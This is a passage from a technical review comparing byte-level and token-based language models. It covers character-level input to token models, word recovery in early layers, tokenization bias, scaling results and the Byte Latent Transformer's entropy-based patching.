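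None of these models read bytes, and the test would have to change for one that did. A byte-level model receives the last digit as a separate byte, and that digit alone gives the remainder modulo 2, 5 and 10, so a high score would show very little. Remainders modulo 3 or 7 depend on all the digits and would be more informative.

### The missing direct comparison

A brief literature search found no study that measures, layer by layer, how similar the hidden states of a byte-level model are to those of a matched token-based one, though such a study may exist. Wang and colleagues come closest, but their evidence about this similarity is indirect. They trained matched pairs of models on approximately the same amount of text, then compared the two kinds of model by performance and by their response to an intervention in the middle layers. They also examined attention during copying, but only in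 a byte-level model.

Such a study would need reference scores as well as an untrained baseline. Comparing two token models that differ only in their random starting weights would show the highest similarity to expect. Comparing two with different tokenizers would show how much a smaller change than switching from tokens to bytes reduces similarity. If the byte model resembled a token model about as closely as two token models with different tokenizers resembled each other, it would be hard to argue that the middle layers depend on a vocabulary.

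## Token-trained models given text one character at a time

Researchers can change a model's input unit without training a new model. A tokenizer's vocabulary is built by merging single bytes or characters into longer tokens, and the single ones stay in the vocabulary. A vocabulary that contains " cat" therefore also contains the space, "c", "a" and "t", so the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. The tokenizer always produces the same split, called the canonical tokenization, but an experimenter can bypass it and give the model single characters. Because the weights and the text stay the same, any change in the model's answers must come from the new token boundaries or the longer input.

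Splitting the prompt into single characters should seriously impair a token-trained model if its middle layers compute with vocabulary items, since almost every item differs from the one the model would normally receive for that text. If the middle layers compute with meanings, the first layers might still recover the words from their letters.

### How much performance survives

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models, meaning models with extra training in answering requests. They ran 20 benchmarks with the canonical tokens, with a random finer segmentation, and with single characters. On average the models kept these shares of their canonical scores:

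| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages somewhat overstate how much ability the models kept, because part of any multiple-choice score comes from guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option school science questions, giving the models text one character at a time lowered Qwen's accuracy from 94.4% to 90.8% and OLMo's from 85.4% to 36.4%. OLMo kept 43% of its score, but only about a fifth of its margin over guessing.

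A few tasks became easier. With single characters, Llama's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. In arithmetic with ten-digit numbers, grouping the digits in threes from the right instead of the left raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. But on CUTE, all three models did worse with single characters, Llama by 15.3 percentage points. The benefit of having every letter visible apparently did not make up for the unfamiliar form of the rest of the prompt.

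English is a favourable case. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models on six tasks in 27 languages. When the text was split into single characters, Llama-3.1-8B lost 41% of its score on average, Gemma 3 lost 21% and Qwen3 lost 16%. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. They also tried unusual segmentations within 5% of the canonical length, and most of the loss remained, so longer input cannot be the main cause.

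Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, write much worse than tuned models when given a prompt in single characters, producing text such as "I aam glade tio hear". But when Zheng and colleagues asked Llama's base model to repeat a word split in an unusual way, it succeeded 90.8% of the time, against 92.0% for the tuned version. Their explanation is that both versions recognise the word but treat the odd segmentation as a misspelling. A base model continues text in the style it receives, so it produces more misspellings, while a tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like.

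Two further experiments by Zheng and colleagues support this. When they tuned a small Llama model without the template that separates the request from the answer, common English words made up 7% of its output, compared with 79% with the template. They also showed models a misspelled word in its usual tokens and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The base model scored 48.2% and the tuned model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that could not do the task would also score about 50%, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the first.

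### How early layers join word pieces

Token models often have to assemble words from pieces. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east".

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how models assemble words from pieces by splitting words that normally have a token of their own, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the hidden state at the last piece with the vectors in the model's input lookup table. This is the logit lens with the input table in place of the output table, because the aim was to identify the word just read rather than the next one. In the 32-layer version of Llama 2, the original word's vector was the nearest at layer 15 in more than 80% of cases, and it was the nearest in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. When typing errors caused the splits,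 it was the nearest in about 40% of cases at the best layer.

Longer or rarer words have no vector of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the state at the word's last piece, as if it were a single token, into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 wrote out all the pieces correctly 64% of the time. For 77.4% of the words, it succeeded with a state from at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the model has an "inner lexicon" that extends beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary.

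As a model combines tokens into a word, the individual tokens become harder to read from its hidden states. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to predict the current token and its neighbours from each hidden state. At the last token of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens. "Erasure" may be too strong a word, since the information could still be there in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

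Feucht and colleagues also used the drop in accuracy to list the units each model forms. In Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they found for Llama 2 were multi-token words or names. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, the share was 5%, and many of the other sequences were phrases such as "gold medalists". This could mean that the inner units grow with the tokenizer's units, which would be a form of tokenizer dependence. However, the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text, so the lists are a poor guide to the whole inner lexicon.

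*Inside the LLM Word Factory* reports that Llama 2 joins the pieces of a word mostly in its second layer. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, carries a signal from the first piece to the last. The feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, then combines that signal with the last piece. The evidence comes from pairs of splits that share a last piece, such as "po" + "or", which the model joins well, and "err" + "or", which it joins badly. Copying the second layer's attention output from a successful split into a failed one moved the final result an average of 53% of the way toward the successful split's word.

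The model's predictions depend on where a word is split. After "ad" + "vanced", they nearly matched those for the intact word. But after "advance" + "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had started a new word.

Kaplan and colleagues thought that the feed-forward layers retrieve a stored entry for each word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* disputes this, because gradually strengthening the second layer's feed-forward output improved the reconstruction smoothly, without the jump that a successful lookup should cause. If the paper is right, the model computes the word from its pieces without an internal list. This evidence is not conclusive, because an average over many words could look smooth even if each word jumped at its own threshold.

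### Word recovery, step by step

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the same process when a whole prompt arrives as single characters. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they compared each hidden state with the lookup table. They kept the five best-matching vocabulary items at each character and pooled them over the whole prompt. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens the tokenizer would normally have produced and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ is the pooled set after layer $\ell$, the recovery score is

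$$R^{(\ell)}=\frac{|\mathcal{T}\cap\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

"The cats slept." has four tokens, so it would score 0.75 if every token except " slept" appeared in the pool. A token counts wherever in the prompt it appears. This rule is lenient, but restricting the search to the word's own letters lowered the scores only slightly.

On ARC-Easy, the best layer of each model gave these scores:

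| Model | Accuracy with usual tokens | Change with single characters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Gemma recovered most of the tokens in its early layers, and they stayed readable through the final layer. Llama recovered about a quarter of them early and most of the rest only in the middle and late layers.

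To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them from the hidden states. If $w_t$ is the vector for token *t* in the output table and $h_j^{(\ell)}$ is the state at one of the token's letters after layer $\ell$, they replaced that state with

$$h_j^{(\ell)}-\langle h_j^{(\ell)},w_t\rangle\,w_t$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how far the state points along the word's vector. If the state is (3, 4) and the word's vector is (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the subtraction leaves (0, 4). The subtraction removes exactly the state's component along the word's vector only if $w_t$ has length 1. They repeated this in every layer from a chosen starting point to the last.

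Accuracy fell substantially in all three models when the removal started in the early layers. Starting later did less harm, and starting in the late layers did almost none. In Llama, an early start badly damaged performance even though only a quarter of the tokens were readable by then. Removing the many tokens that became readable later hardly mattered. Yang and colleagues infer that the models depend on the recovered words mainly in the early layers, to interpret the prompt.

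Starting the removal earlier also means removing the word's vector in more layers, so some of the extra damage may have built up over the depth of the network. Yang and colleagues also do not describe a comparison in which they remove an unrelated word's vector, which would show how much harm any such subtraction does.

Kaplan and colleagues ran a control of this kind in a smaller experiment. They split country names in two and asked Llama 2 for each country's capital, which it gave correctly 88% of the time. Cancelling the feed-forward outputs that matched the country's name lowered accuracy to 41%, while cancelling the same number of random ones lowered it only to 74%. This makes it more credible that the reassembled word plays a causal role, at least in Llama 2.

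Yang and colleagues also prevented the letters of each word from attending to one another. Doing so in the first five layers lowered the recovery score in every model. In one example, they blocked attention only among the letters of "France" in the question "What is the capital of France?" The probability of "Paris" dropped from 0.9998 to 0.18, with "Rome" next at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model's most likely answers were still capital cities, but it no longer reliably identified the country.

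### Prompts that stop in mid-word

The tokenizer has a more obvious effect on a model's predictions. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short Python function whose argument is called `aa`. The prompt stops at `return 5 + a`, where the obvious next character is another "a". The model gives that character a probability of zero and predicts a line break instead.

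This happens because the tokenizer turns every "aa" into a single token, so in the training text the token "a" was never followed by another "a" in such a place. The model has learned this correctly, and when the prompt ends with the token "a", it predicts that the name is complete.

Phan and colleagues analyse a language with only two letters, in which an A is followed by B with probability α and by another A with probability 1 − α. The tokenizer's vocabulary is A, B and AA, and it merges two As whenever it can. Then

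$$P(\text{next is A}\mid\text{text “A”})=1-\alpha,\qquad P(\text{next is A}\mid\text{token A})=0$$

A byte-level model of this language and the corresponding token model are statistically equivalent, meaning they give every complete text the same probability. But they predict the next letter differently, because the token A also implies that no second A follows. Phan and colleagues call this difference tokenization bias.

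They also show how to remove it without retraining. Instead of using one token sequence for the prompt, their method adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that the tokenizer could have produced for a text beginning with the prompt:

$$P(x)=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{cover}(x)}P(t)$$

Here *x* is the prompt as a string of bytes, and cover(*x*) is the set of all valid token sequences that spell out *x* and whose last token starts inside *x* but may run past its end. With the small vocabulary in the paper's example, "yummy" has three such sequences: "yum" + "my", "yum" + "myu" and "yum" + "m" + "yum". Ordinary prompting uses only the first. The exact probability of a given next byte is *P* of the prompt with that byte added, divided by *P* of the prompt alone.

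In one test, CodeLlama, a programming model, had to fill gaps in Python code, and many prompts ended inside a token. Using the exact byte probabilities raised the share of tasks it solved from 45.0% to 63.9%. With a prompt format that avoids the problem by placing a marker before the gap, the share rose only from 64.9% to 65.7%.

The problem also occurs outside code. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) points out that a token in Chinese or Japanese can cover several words, so a prompt may end inside a token even when its last word is complete. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that this is common in natural use of languages without reliable spaces, and that it significantly degrades the text the model generates next.

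Different next-byte predictions are therefore not evidence that byte-level and token-based models have different middle layers, since a single network can produce both sets of predictions. Hidden states in the middle of a word are also hard to compare. After "Hello wor", a byte-level model has received the first three letters of a word, while a token model has received "wor" as a finished token, which would rarely have come before "ld" in its training text.

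### Restored words or restored tokens

Phan and colleagues also prove that if the tokenizer always merges a sequence such as "c" + "a" + "t", the unmerged sequence has probability zero in the training data, so its correct continuation is undefined. Models are therefore not directly trained to answer questions in this form. Qwen still keeps about 90% of its performance, which is strong evidence that its middle layers do not need the usual tokens as input.

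Token-trained models given single characters might still depend on the hidden states that canonical tokens produce. The later layers learned to work with those states, so the early layers may rebuild them just to convert the characters into the format the rest of the network requires. If so, word recovery is itself a form of tokenizer dependence. The recovery score cannot rule this out, because it detects only the original tokens and would miss any other unit.

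Qwen's results fit this reading less well. Its score never rose much above half, and for tokens of five or more characters it reached only 39%. Yet across Yang and colleagues' four benchmarks, Qwen lost about as little accuracy as Gemma and far less than Llama. Qwen may represent many words in a form it can use even though that form isn't near any vocabulary vector. The score may also have missed some of these words. Yang and colleagues could not explain the differences between model families. Within a family, though, models with stronger early recovery lost less accuracy. On ARC-Easy, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 24.5 points, while the one with 7 billion lost 2.3.

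Words that never had their own token are better evidence against a strict token-space view. Llama 2 had no single token to restore for these words, but in most cases it still built one state that worked as the whole word. This fits the intermediate view, in which the middle layers need units of about word size but can assemble them from different pieces.

Ghosh and Jyothi report a result that seems to point the other way. They matched sentences with their translations by comparing hidden states, and unusual segmentations made the matching less accurate in all three models. But they used states from the last layer, where a model computes its next-token prediction, so the test shows little about the middle layers.

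None of these experiments can show whether the word-sized units came from the tokenizer or from the spaces between words. The models learned most common words as single tokens, and text given one character at a time still contains the spaces. A byte-level model trained from scratch also receives the spaces, but it has no previously learned tokens to restore.

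## Byte Transformers without built-in patches

Flat byte models, in which every layer works on single bytes, are the simplest place to look for word-sized states learned without tokens. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) counts ByT5, MambaByte and the 6.5-billion-parameter EvaByte among them. Wang and colleagues compare flat byte models with token models most fully, but researchers were already looking for word meanings in a flat byte model in 2019.

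### Word similarity in a 2019 byte model

In *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019) trained a 40-layer Transformer with 836 million parameters on short English sentences. Only 66,000 of the parameters were in the table of byte vectors, so almost everything the model learned about words had to be in its layers. Its loss was 0.874 bits per byte, the same as that of a word-based model with 1 billion parameters.

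They then gave the model single words, each followed by a space, and took the hidden state at the space. For pairs of words from seven standard tests, they compared the similarity of the two states with human ratings of how similar or related the words are. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the human raters put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

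On most tests the score rose through the first 10 layers, then stayed level or fell slightly over the remaining 30. The early rise roughly fits the semantic-space view, in which the first layers should turn spelling into meaning. But on Rare Words and SimLex-999, the scores dipped between layers 4 and 6 and then rose through layer 40. Choe and colleagues suggest that the model may store words at different depths according to how common they are. This would explain the result for Rare Words better than the one for SimLex-999.

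The byte model's best scores were low, between 0.31 and 0.46. Swivel, a set of word vectors, scored between 0.40 and 0.76 on six of the same tests. The comparison favoured Swivel because it was trained on about four times as many words and its scores left out any word it had no vector for. The byte model was also trained on whole sentences, so isolated words were unfamiliar input. The results show that the hidden states contain some information about what words mean, but not whether they contain as much as a token model's states would.

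### Averaged inputs and hashed byte strings

Wang and colleagues trained byte models and token models of the same design. The token models have a vocabulary of 49,152 items. One layer in four uses ordinary attention, and the others use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent mechanism that keeps a running summary of the text instead of accessing every earlier position. The usual training recipe worked less well on bytes, so the researchers changed the early training and the input of the byte models.

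For the first 30% of training, the byte model receives the average of four consecutive byte vectors as a single input and predicts the next four bytes together. Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle describe this technique, token-superposition training, in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026). If $B_i$ is a group of four bytes $T_{i,1}$ to $T_{i,4}$, the loss for that group is

$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\ln p\,(T_{i,j}\mid B_1,\ldots,B_{i-1})$$

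After "The ", for instance, the model makes one prediction, and training raises the probability of "c", "a", "t" and "s" regardless of their order. The remaining 70% of training uses ordinary next-byte prediction. Each early step covers four times as much text, so the whole schedule covers 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 = 1.9 times as much for the same number of steps.

Peng and colleagues developed the method for token models. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it lowered the final loss from 2.808 to 2.676. When they replaced the input and output tables with random ones between the two phases, the loss was 2.938, worse than without averaging. They take this as evidence that a model's inner layers are highly sensitive to how its input and output are represented. However, the vocabulary stayed the same, and only the vectors for its items changed. Layers that worked purely on meanings would also have to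 adapt to the new vectors, so the result doesn't favour the token-space view.

The change to the input gives the byte model information about longer strings. At each byte, the model also looks up the last five, six, seven and eight bytes and averages the results with the vector for the byte itself:

$$e_i=\frac{1}{5}\Bigl[E(x_i)+\sum_{n=5}^{8}E_n\bigl(\text{Hash}(x_{i-n+1},\ldots,x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

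*E* is the ordinary table of byte vectors, and $E_n$ is a separate table for strings of *n* bytes. At the "s" of "The cats slept.", the four strings are " cats", "e cats", "he cats" and "The cats". There are about a trillion possible five-byte strings, but each table has only 32,768 rows. A formula called a hash therefore assigns each string to a row, and unrelated strings often share one.

These hashed embeddings make the byte model a less pure test of tokenizer dependence. The model has no vocabulary of words, but it can still learn something close to a vector for " cats" in its input tables. It has no such tables on the output side. The input tables don't mark word boundaries, because the model looks up strings at every byte, whether or not they line up with words.

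### Results at equal size and at equal compute

Wang and colleagues described the loss *L* of each kind of model with a standard scaling formula:

$$L(M,V)=E+A\,M^{-\alpha}+B\,V^{-\beta}$$

Here *M* is the computation per byte or token during training, which grows with model size, and *V* is the amount of training text in bytes. They estimated the constants from many trained models. The formula gives the best compromise between a larger model and more text for any compute budget.

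The best byte models had lower loss than the best token models with the same number of parameters, but higher loss at equal training compute. With a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, for example, the paper's constants give 1.12 bits per byte for byte models and 1.07 for token models. Both results can hold because a token covers 4.56 bytes on average, so a byte model runs its layers four or five times on text that a token model processes in one step.

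To see how much this extra computation matters, they trained token models that pass the text through the same layers four times:

$$H^{(r)}=\Phi\bigl(H^{(r-1)}\bigr),\qquad r=1,\ldots,4$$

$H^{(0)}$ stands for the input vectors and Φ for the whole stack of layers. Repeating the stack adds computation but no parameters. It closed most of the loss gap, and the four-pass token models beat the standard byte models on a set of 21 question-answering tasks. Most of the byte models' advantage at equal size therefore seems to come from the extra computation, not from using bytes instead of tokens.

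The byte models probably also had more training text. Wang and colleagues say the amounts were approximately equal, but their figures for batch size and averaging imply about 159 billion bytes for the byte model with 1 billion parameters and 96 billion for the token model. On the question-answering tasks, the byte model scored 54.3% and the token model 52.8%, a difference that the extra text and computation could easily explain.

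Plain byte models do somewhat worse than token models. Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, trained standard Transformers without averaging or hashed embeddings. With 717 million parameters each and the same amount of text, their token model averaged 46.2% on seven reasoning benchmarks and their byte model averaged 44.2%. Byte models needed 7.9 times as much compute as token models to reach a loss of 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8.

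Lee and colleagues estimate that the two kinds of model would perform equally well at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, more than six times their largest budget. The curves that Wang and colleagues fitted would meet at around 10²¹ if extended. Both figures are extrapolations, but both imply that the compute penalty for bytes shrinks with scale. That trend would be hard to explain if models always needed vocabulary items.

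The studies also appear to disagree about how much text a byte model needs. Wang and colleagues found that the best byte models used about 3.2 times as much text per parameter as the best token models. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best ratio of bytes to parameters hardly depends on how coarsely the tokenizer cuts the text. The special training recipe may account for most of this disagreement. At 10¹⁹ operations, Wang and colleagues' constants give 164 bytes per parameter for their byte models. Without averaging or hashing, the figure for byte models is only 52, close to the 42 for token models.

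In their results on CUTE, the spelling benchmark, the fine-tuned token model with 1 billion parameters deleted the right letter from 32.2% of ordinary words and 98.2% of random letter strings. It swapped letters correctly in 9.6% of ordinary words and 73.1% of random strings. The random strings were probably easier because a tokenizer cuts them into very short pieces, which leaves most letters visible. The model could therefore carry out both operations, and its trouble with ordinary words came from the input.

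### What tokens contribute to training

Tokens shorten the text, mark boundaries and supply a large vocabulary all at once, so comparing byte and token models cannot show which of these matters. In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) trained a byte model with 1.7 billion parameters and, in each experiment, gave it one property that tokens normally provide. Most of these changes lasted for the first 50,000 of 100,000 training steps.

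| Property of tokens | Imitation in the byte model | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| More text per step | One input made from four bytes | Large gain that lasted |
| Known token ends | A marker on the last byte of each token | Large gain, but only with the marker present |
| Known token starts | A marker on the first byte of each token | Smaller gain, partly kept without the marker |
| Distances counted in tokens | One position number for all bytes of a token | Gain that did not clearly last |
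| Large input vocabulary | 71 million extra parameters for short byte strings | Small gain |
| Loss averaged per token | A rescaled training loss | Almost none |
| Prediction of whole tokens | An output table of tokens | Worse than the plain byte model |

End markers help partly by revealing what comes next. In the tokenizer Gigant and colleagues used, a space can only follow the end of a token, so a byte without an end marker cannot have a space after it. Inside words, start markers can also reveal some information about later bytes, although Gigant and colleagues say they reveal none. If a tokenizer merges "bc" before "ab", for example, a start marker on the "b" of "abc" indicates that a "c" may follow.

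A more informative test measured the loss without the markers. Models trained with start markers still did better than the plain byte model, while models trained with end markers did not. Gigant and colleagues conclude that models learn something about the structure of text from start markers and retain it when the markers are removed. They connect this with the fact that tokens often coincide with meaningful parts of English words.

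These results fit the intermediate view fairly well. Boundaries helped the model learn, even when it later had to work without them. Of the features that involve vocabulary items most directly, a larger input table helped slightly and predicting whole tokens did harm. If language models needed to organise their computation around vocabulary items, we would expect an output table of tokens to be more useful.

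Gigant and colleagues measured only loss and did not examine the middle layers. They also tested the properties one at a time, so they could not see how throughput and boundaries interact. Their text was mostly English, and start markers might help much less in a language whose words the tokenizer cuts in less meaningful places.

### Where attention gathers during copying

A flat byte model might learn the boundaries by itself. Lee and colleagues found that their byte models were most uncertain about the next byte where a token would begin and much more confident within the token. They used this uncertainty to predict where the Llama 2 tokenizer starts its tokens. A byte that starts a token has higher uncertainty than one that does not about 83% of the time.

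This is weak evidence about the middle layers, because the first letter of a word is harder to guess than the last in any language, and a table of letter frequencies would show some of the same pattern. Evidence of grouping inside the network has to come from the hidden states or from how the layers use them.

To study attention during copying, Wang and colleagues gave their 1-billion-parameter byte model an instruction to copy a phrase, followed by two copies of the phrase. They measured the attention from each byte in the second copy to each byte in the first, averaged over ten phrases and all attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer). Each phrase had six five-letter words, as in "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily".

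During copying, attention in the middle layers gathered on a few positions near the ends of words, and several consecutive letters of the copy drew on the same position. A model that copied byte by byte would attend to a different position for each letter, so this pattern suggests that the state at those positions contains information about the whole word. The pattern also appeared when the phrases had no spaces, so it does not depend on a visible separator. It still appeared in layer 24 of 28 when vertical bars, semicolons or the word "and" separated the words.

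This is the best evidence so far that a flat byte model forms word-sized groups, but the choice of phrases weakens it. All the words have five letters, and the shortest strings in the hashed input tables are also five bytes long. The five-byte lookup therefore covers a whole word only at the word's last letter. The model may attend to those positions partly because the input already contains a vector for the word there. A cleaner test would use phrases with words of different lengths, or a byte model without hashed embeddings.

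Lee and colleagues provide indirect evidence that byte models depend on keeping neighbouring bytes together. They shuffled the training text in the same way every time and gave the model each unit's original position. Complete shuffling hurt byte models much more than token models, since a token's letters stay together when tokens are shuffled, and a byte means very little without its neighbours. Byte models recovered partly when blocks of four or eight bytes stayed intact. They recovered most when the blocks stayed in order and only the bytes within each block were shuffled, even though this disrupts spelling.

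The same difference appeared in masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden parts of a text instead of predicting from left to right. Byte models of this type needed about 34 times as much compute as token models to reach a loss of 1.2 bits per byte. Byte models may therefore have difficulty forming word-like groups unless training always gives them the preceding letters.

### Running seven layers on pooled states

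Attention maps show which states a layer uses, but not whether those states are enough for the rest of the computation. Wang and colleagues tested this by making some layers of the trained model work on groups of bytes instead of single bytes, without changing the model's weights.

A smaller byte model with 200 million parameters first divides the prompt into spans, starting a new one wherever the next byte is especially hard to predict. The Byte Latent Transformer, a patch model, uses a similar rule to cut its patches. The number of spans is a quarter of the number of bytes. The large model processes the prompt normally through layer 20. Its states within each span $P_j$ are then averaged into one vector:

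$$z_j=\frac{1}{|P_j|}\sum_{i\in P_j}h_i$$

Layers 21 to 27 process only these averages. The last step restores the original resolution by adding each span's change across those layers, $\Delta_j$, to the earlier byte states:

$$\hat h_i=h_i+\Delta_{j(i)}$$

Here *j*(*i*) is the most recent span that has ended by byte *i*. Layer 28 then works on single bytes again. For "The cats slept.", the spans might be "The ", "cats ", "slept" and ".". The "t" of "cats" keeps its own state from layer 20 and receives the change computed for "The ", because its span is not yet complete. The space after "cats" is the first byte to receive the change for "cats ".

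With layers 21 to 27 pooled in this way, the byte model performed almost as well as before on spelling, general knowledge and questions about images. Wang and colleagues conclude that a quarter of its layers can work on local groups alone. In the matching token model, the same pooling substantially reduced performance for nearly every range of layers they tried.

The comparison is less fair than it looks because both models shorten their sequences fourfold. A span in the byte model covers about four bytes, less than an average English word with its space, while a span in the token model covers about four tokens, or 18 bytes, which is three or four words. For example, the token model would merge the four tokens of "The cats slept." into a single vector. A fairer comparison would pool spans of equal length in bytes, and at four bytes the token model would hardly need any pooling.

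Training also favoured the byte model, which received averages of four bytes for the first 30% of training, while the token model never received averaged inputs. This early averaging differed from the later pooling because it combined input vectors in fixed groups, but it may have made the byte model more tolerant of pooling. Given both differences, the token model's failure mainly suggests that its layers cannot work on several words merged into one vector, as the intermediate view would predict. It is weak evidence about whether bytes and tokens lead to different middle layers.

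The byte model's success is more informative, but pooling did not discard the letters, because the states from layer 20 remain available at every byte and the pooled layers only add to them. It is also unclear how much those layers normally contribute to processing the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that removing recovered words from the late layers of token models did almost no harm. If the byte model performed equally well with layers 21 to 27 skipped for the prompt, we would learn very little from its tolerance of pooling.

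The layers where pooling does little harm also come late in the network, not in the middle. Performance began to recover only when pooling started at around layer 17, and the stable range began at layer 21 of 28. Earlier layers may still need separate bytes, which would count against the view that the middle of the network works on meanings or word-sized units. But averaging may also be a poor way to combine the states in each span. If information about a word collects at its last letter, as the copying experiment suggests, averaging mixes that state with others that reflect only part of the word. Using the last state in each span might work in earlier layers too.

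If the semantic-space view is right, the last layers should need bytes again, because they prepare the spelling of the output. The result does not contradict this, because Wang and colleagues pooled only the prompt, and every newly generated byte passed through all the layers separately. The model did not have to spell out the prompt again, so its late layers did not need the prompt's separate bytes.

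### How losses are distributed within words

Byte and token models also distribute their losses very differently. Wang and colleagues divided the loss on each token by its length in bytes, so that they could compare it with the losses on single bytes. In their models with 1 billion parameters, these were the shares of text with very low and very high losses:

| Loss in bits per byte | Byte model | Token model |
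|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | 23.3% | 1.5% |
| Up to 0.1 | 56.6% | 16.3% |
| More than 4 | 7.43% | 2.35% |

The flat byte model predicts more than half of the bytes with almost no loss, but a small share is very hard to predict. The hard bytes tend to come at the beginning of a word or word piece, and the easy ones complete it. Two patch models, BLT and H-Net, had nearly the same distribution of easy and hard bytes.

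Wang and colleagues then averaged the byte model's losses over the bytes of each token. The resulting distribution almost matched the token model's. Suppose the byte model's losses on the five bytes of " cats" are 1, 6, 2, 0.9 and 0.1 bits, which total 10 bits, or 2 bits per byte. A token model that gives " cats" a probability of 1 in 1,024 also has a loss of 10 bits, so both models have the same average loss per byte on this word, even though the byte model's loss varies widely from one byte to the next.

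The Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 tokenizers gave similar results, and they place most of their boundaries in the same positions. Fixed groups of four bytes gave a poorer match, with too many very low averages and too few very high ones. The positions of the boundaries therefore matter as well as the average group length.

The two models could match in this way and still have completely different hidden states. A word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its bytes, so two models that predict words about equally well will have similar losses once the byte losses in each word are added up. Similar distributions of losses also don't show that the same words are difficult for both models. The match does rule out one possible sign of tokenizer dependence, because it shows that the large difference in raw losses comes mostly from how the text is divided when the losses are counted.

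A test of speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes the next several units and a large one checks them together, gave a similar result. This technique can speed up text generation. On existing text, the byte model with 200 million parameters agreed with the larger one for an average of 9.5 bytes before the first disagreement. The token models agreed for an average of 2.8 tokens, which also contained 9.5 bytes, so the small models could predict equally long stretches of text with either unit. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the byte models' runs were 3.4 times as long, but that ratio compares a number of bytes with a number of tokens.

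## The Byte Latent Transformer: patches cut where the next byte is hard to predict

Wang and colleagues' flat byte model predicted more than half of its bytes with almost no loss, but it ran every layer on every byte. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), developed at Meta, avoids much of this computation by grouping bytes into patches and running its large core network once per patch. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) presents BLT as the first byte-level design to match token-based models at scale.

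### Cutting text by entropy

BLT starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. Earlier patch models cut text by simple rules. MegaByte starts a patch after a fixed number of bytes, so it may divide the same word differently in different places. SpaceByte starts one after each space or similar character, which works well in English but not in every language.

The estimate of uncertainty comes from a separate byte-level model with 100 million parameters. At each position this small model gives a probability to each of the 256 possible values of the next byte, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is:

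$$H(x_i)=-\sum_{v=0}^{255}p(x_i=v\mid x_{<i})\,\log_2 p(x_i=v\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all the bytes before position *i*. The entropy is 0 bits if the small model gives one value of the next byte a probability of 1, and 8 bits if it gives all 256 values the same probability. If it gives one value a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

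A new patch starts at byte *i* when $H(x_i)$ is above a threshold θ. These are invented entropies for "The cats slept.", with "␣" for a space:

| Byte | T | h | e | ␣ | c | a | t | s | ␣ | s | l | e | p | t | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

With a threshold of 2 bits, the patches are "The ", "cats ", "s" and "lept.". With a threshold of 3 bits, "slept." becomes a single patch. A higher threshold gives longer patches and fewer steps for the core, so developers set it to get the average patch length they want. In one real sentence, both the "G" and the "e" of "George R.R. Martin" were hard for the small model to predict, so the "G" became one patch and the rest of the name became another.

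Pagnoni and colleagues also tried a rule that cuts where the entropy rises sharply from one byte to the next:

$$H(x_i)-H(x_{i-1})>\theta_r$$

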